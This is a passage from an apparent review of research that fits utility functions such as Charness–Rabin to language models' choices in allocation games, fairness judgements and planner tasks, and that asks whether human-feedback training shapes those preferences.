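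Even from the stable answers, we can learn little about the weights, because we cannot estimate λ and δ separately from choices over a fixed sum. The Grok, Gemini and Llama models often gave away more than half. Under the Charness–Rabin function, giving away more than half never ranks above an equal split, because it lowers both the giver's payoff and the lowest payoff without raising the total.

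Rewording a prompt can also change a model's apparent motives. Under Lu and colleagues' original prompt for the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 95 percent of the time with a player who had just defected. A tester who used only that prompt would have concluded that GPT-4o willingly helps people who betray it. Under the refined prompt, it cooperated with defectors 2 percent of the time, while its cooperation as first mover stayed almost the same.

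Fitted weights can also misrepresent the choices they were fitted to. Two studies fitted the Fehr–Schmidt function to models' play in the ultimatum game. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found more guilt and less envy than in people, and *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated an envy weight of 0.454 and a guilt weight of 0.542 for Google's Gemma. But the second study also reports that Gemma accepted almost any positive offer. Accepting 1 unit out of 10 requires an envy weight of at most 0.125, so the envy estimate looks too high unless the sums were very small.

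### Judging one's own share

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, compared models with people on the same questions. The 150 human participants, mostly in the United States and Canada, each answered ten questions about dividing pirate treasure. The participant was one of four pirates sharing ten items, and knew what each item was worth to them. Some questions asked whether the participant found their share acceptable, and others asked whether they wanted to swap with another pirate. The researchers counted refusing to swap as accepting the allocation.

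Seven models answered the same 1,500 questions. The table shows how often people and models accepted three kinds of allocation. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. It is proportional if each person's share is worth at least a quarter of the total value they place on all the items. The last column covers allocations in which the participant's share fell short of a quarter but would have reached it with one more item.

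| Respondent | Envy-free | Proportional | One item short |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 66% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 100% | 47% | 1% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 64% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 48% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 53% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 82% | 58% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 41% | 15% |

Five of the seven models accepted envy-free allocations significantly more often than people did. The differences for DeepSeek-70B and Gemma were not significant. Most models were also much stricter than people about shares that fell slightly short. More capable models did not match people's answers more closely. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matched participant 61 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the much smaller Phi-4.

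High acceptance of envy-free allocations need not reflect a concern for fairness. In half of the treatments with these allocations, participants were asked about swapping, and a selfish player would also refuse to swap when nobody else has a better share. The audit also gives little information about δ, because participants in three of its five treatments did not know how much the others valued their shares, so they could not have worked out the lowest payoff or the total.

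The treatment that revealed these values while asking about swaps is more informative about λ. When a swap would have helped the other pirate at the participant's expense, people made it 17 percent of the time (7 of 41 opportunities). Six of the models never did so, and Gemma did once. But people also made only 48 percent of the swaps that would have left both sides at least as well off, compared with 80 to 85 percent for the models, so some of the seven generous swaps may have been mistakes rather than evidence of greater altruism.

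People accepted 73 percent of allocations when asked whether their share was acceptable, but only 31 percent when offered a swap. Most models' acceptance rates also fell, but DeepSeek-R1's rose from 25 to 46 percent. Han and colleagues argue that these are two different decisions rather than two wordings of the same one. A share can be acceptable even though another is better, so a change between these questions is not a failure in the way that Gemini's response to "BTC" is.

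The written reasoning of three of the models, which another language model sorted by the criterion used, supports this view. When asked about swapping in an allocation that was not envy-free, the models mostly considered only their own gain. When asked about an acceptable share, they more often checked for proportionality or envy. A developer who fitted a utility function to answers to one kind of question could therefore mispredict the model's answers to the other.

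### Dividing goods among other people

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked models to find the fairest way to divide several goods, sometimes along with money, among people who valued them differently. In most of the problems, the model was a planner who received no share. The ten main problems and the human answers came from a questionnaire study by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe (2007). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, answered each problem 100 times.

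Hosseini and Khanna devised a smaller problem that shows how the criteria conflict. The first person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. A planner may leave a good unused.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Payoffs | Criterion it satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | Good 2 | 45 and 40 | Envy-freeness |
| Good 3 | Good 1 | 35 and 35 | Equal value |
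| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | Maximin |
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80 and 40 | Total payoff |

W ranks the third division first if δ is above 2/3 and the fourth first if δ is below 2/3. It never ranks the equal-value division first, which has the smallest minimum and the smallest total of the four.

In one of the main problems, only one division gave everyone the same value. Of the human participants, 32.6 percent proposed it, compared with 1 in 100 answers from GPT-4o and none from the other models. The models clearly differed from people here, but this is not evidence against the Charness–Rabin function as a description of the models. The equal division did not have the highest minimum, and another division would have made somebody better off without making anyone worse off, so the people who chose the equal division departed from W.

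A problem involving money is a better test because the equal division also had the highest minimum payoff. In that problem, 55.1 percent of people chose the equal division, while it appeared in 8 percent of GPT-4o's answers, 2 percent of Gemini's and none of the other two models'. The lowest payoff appears to have had little weight in the models' answers.

The results changed when the models only had to pick the fairest division from a short list. GPT-4o then chose the equal division more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude more than 70 percent of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still chose it less than 2 percent of the time.

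GPT-4o and Claude may therefore have favoured equality but been unable to find the equal division themselves. Their explanations contained errors in comparing values, and they often described handing out the goods one at a time to whoever valued each highly, which rarely produces equality. Telling the models to care about minimising inequality did not help much. GPT-4o then found the most equal division about 17 percent of the time, and the other models hardly ever did.

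### Separating preferences from errors

The three-goods problem shows how an error can look like a preference. Suppose a model has a δ of 0.8 and should therefore choose payoffs of 45 and 65. If it instead gives each good to the person who values it most, the payoffs are 80 and 40. A tester who assumes that the model made no errors will infer a δ below 2/3. Retraining the model to give more weight to the lowest payoff would then change a weight that was already right. Listing the possible divisions, or letting the model use a program to search through them, would be more likely to help.

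*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences and errors together. Three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) played three games with a scripted partner whose strategy the prompt disclosed. In one game, contributing tokens cost the player money but raised joint earnings. In another, contributions reduced the risk of a loss, and in the third, the players drew on a shared resource that could run out. Each game had 500 scenarios of up to five rounds, and every action also had a stated effect on the environment.

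Their utility function has weights for the environment, own payoff, the partner's payoff and the gap between the two payoffs. With two people, the lower payoff is half the total minus half the gap, so the lack of a separate term for it makes no difference. Leaving the environment aside, the two-person Charness–Rabin function is a special case of theirs.

The model of errors lets a player look ahead to the end of the game or only to the current round. It also includes how heavily the player discounts later rounds, a tendency to repeat the previous action, the precision, and a lapse rate ε, the probability of choosing at random. The probability of an action is

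P = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · P(full planning) + ω · P(one round)] + ε / number of actions

where ω is the probability of looking only one round ahead. Both probabilities inside the brackets come from the logit formula.

A tester can distinguish lapses from low precision only by varying the difference in utility between the options. Suppose a model picks the worse of two options 10 percent of the time when their utilities differ by 100. This could reflect a lapse rate of 20 percent, with half of the random choices being right, or a precision of 0.022. If the difference doubles to 200, the model with lapses still errs 10 percent of the time, but the model with low precision errs only about 1 percent of the time.

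Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 questionnaires and allocation tasks, ten established in research on people and five designed by the researchers. Without instructions about what to value, all three models weighted their own and the other person's payoffs about equally in these tasks and gave almost no weight to the difference between them (in Charness–Rabin terms, λ near 1 and δ near 0). In the games, the same models gave almost no weight to the partner's payoff (λ near 0). The questionnaire weights also underpredicted the models' own earnings in the final round, where planning ahead no longer matters, so poor planning alone cannot explain the mismatch between the questionnaires and the games.

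The researchers then used prompts to give the models 24 different sets of priorities. The fitted weights broadly matched the intended ones, but not exactly. Models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the game about avoiding a loss, 0.88 in the contribution game and 0.42 in the resource game. Fitting both preferences and errors predicted new choices better than fitting only the errors and taking the intended preferences as given, or fitting only the preferences and assuming nearly perfect play. So neither errors nor mistaken priorities alone fully explained why the models' choices departed from the intended priorities.

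Weights fitted in one game also carried over to the others. Together with the fitted errors, they usually predicted a model's actions at least as well as assuming that it followed its instructed priorities perfectly. This is good evidence that the estimates capture more than habits specific to one game. However, each game and each set of priorities had only one wording, so the estimates might not hold under the kind of changes that affected Gemini in the dictator game. Abels and colleagues also acknowledge that other combinations of preferences and errors could explain the same choices.

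### Whether human feedback is responsible

If a careful test gives a model a δ of 0.3 and a group of people a δ of 0.8, the ratings used in training may not have caused the difference. The model's tendency could come from its pretraining text, the example answers used in fine-tuning or the system prompt. The raters may also have had a lower δ than the comparison group, or have followed instructions unrelated to distribution.

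Comparing a model before and after training rules out some of these explanations. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of several open models on conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Tuning made Llama favour personal preferences considerably more and Qwen slightly more, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards following norms. But instruction-tuned versions have usually had several kinds of training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the ratings. The questions also were not about payoffs.

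The titles of two other papers, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) and *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), state broader conclusions. The distinction between normative and descriptive models matters for allocation tests because raters reward answers they approve of, which may differ from what they would do with their own money. If raters approve of equal splits, a model that gives away half in a dictator game may have accurately learned what they approve of, even though people give away 28 percent on average.

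Han and colleagues trained two of their models directly on the human fairness judgements and compared their results before and after training. Phi-4 matched people better on questions about acceptable shares, but mainly by giving the most common human answer whether or not the allocation was fair. Gemma's accuracy fell by more than 40 percent on questions about swapping. The researchers blame the small dataset. They trained the models to copy answers, without a reward model, so the result does not show what the standard method would do with the same judgements.

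None of these comparisons estimates λ or δ before and after training on ratings. A developer could do this by saving the model just before that stage and training several versions from the saved copy. One version could learn from raters whose choices imply a δ of about 0.9, and another from raters with a δ of about 0.2, with the same prompts and settings. If the two versions then differed in δ on new allocations, the difference would come from the ratings. A third version trained on randomly shuffled ratings would show any change caused by the training process itself.

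The developer could also test each reward model on the same allocations, using answers that differ only in the numbers. If a reward model's scores imply a δ of 0.9 but the language model trained on them behaves as if δ were 0.3, the raters' criterion was lost after the reward model was fitted. If the reward model's δ is already 0.3, the developer should look at the ratings and how the reward model combined them.
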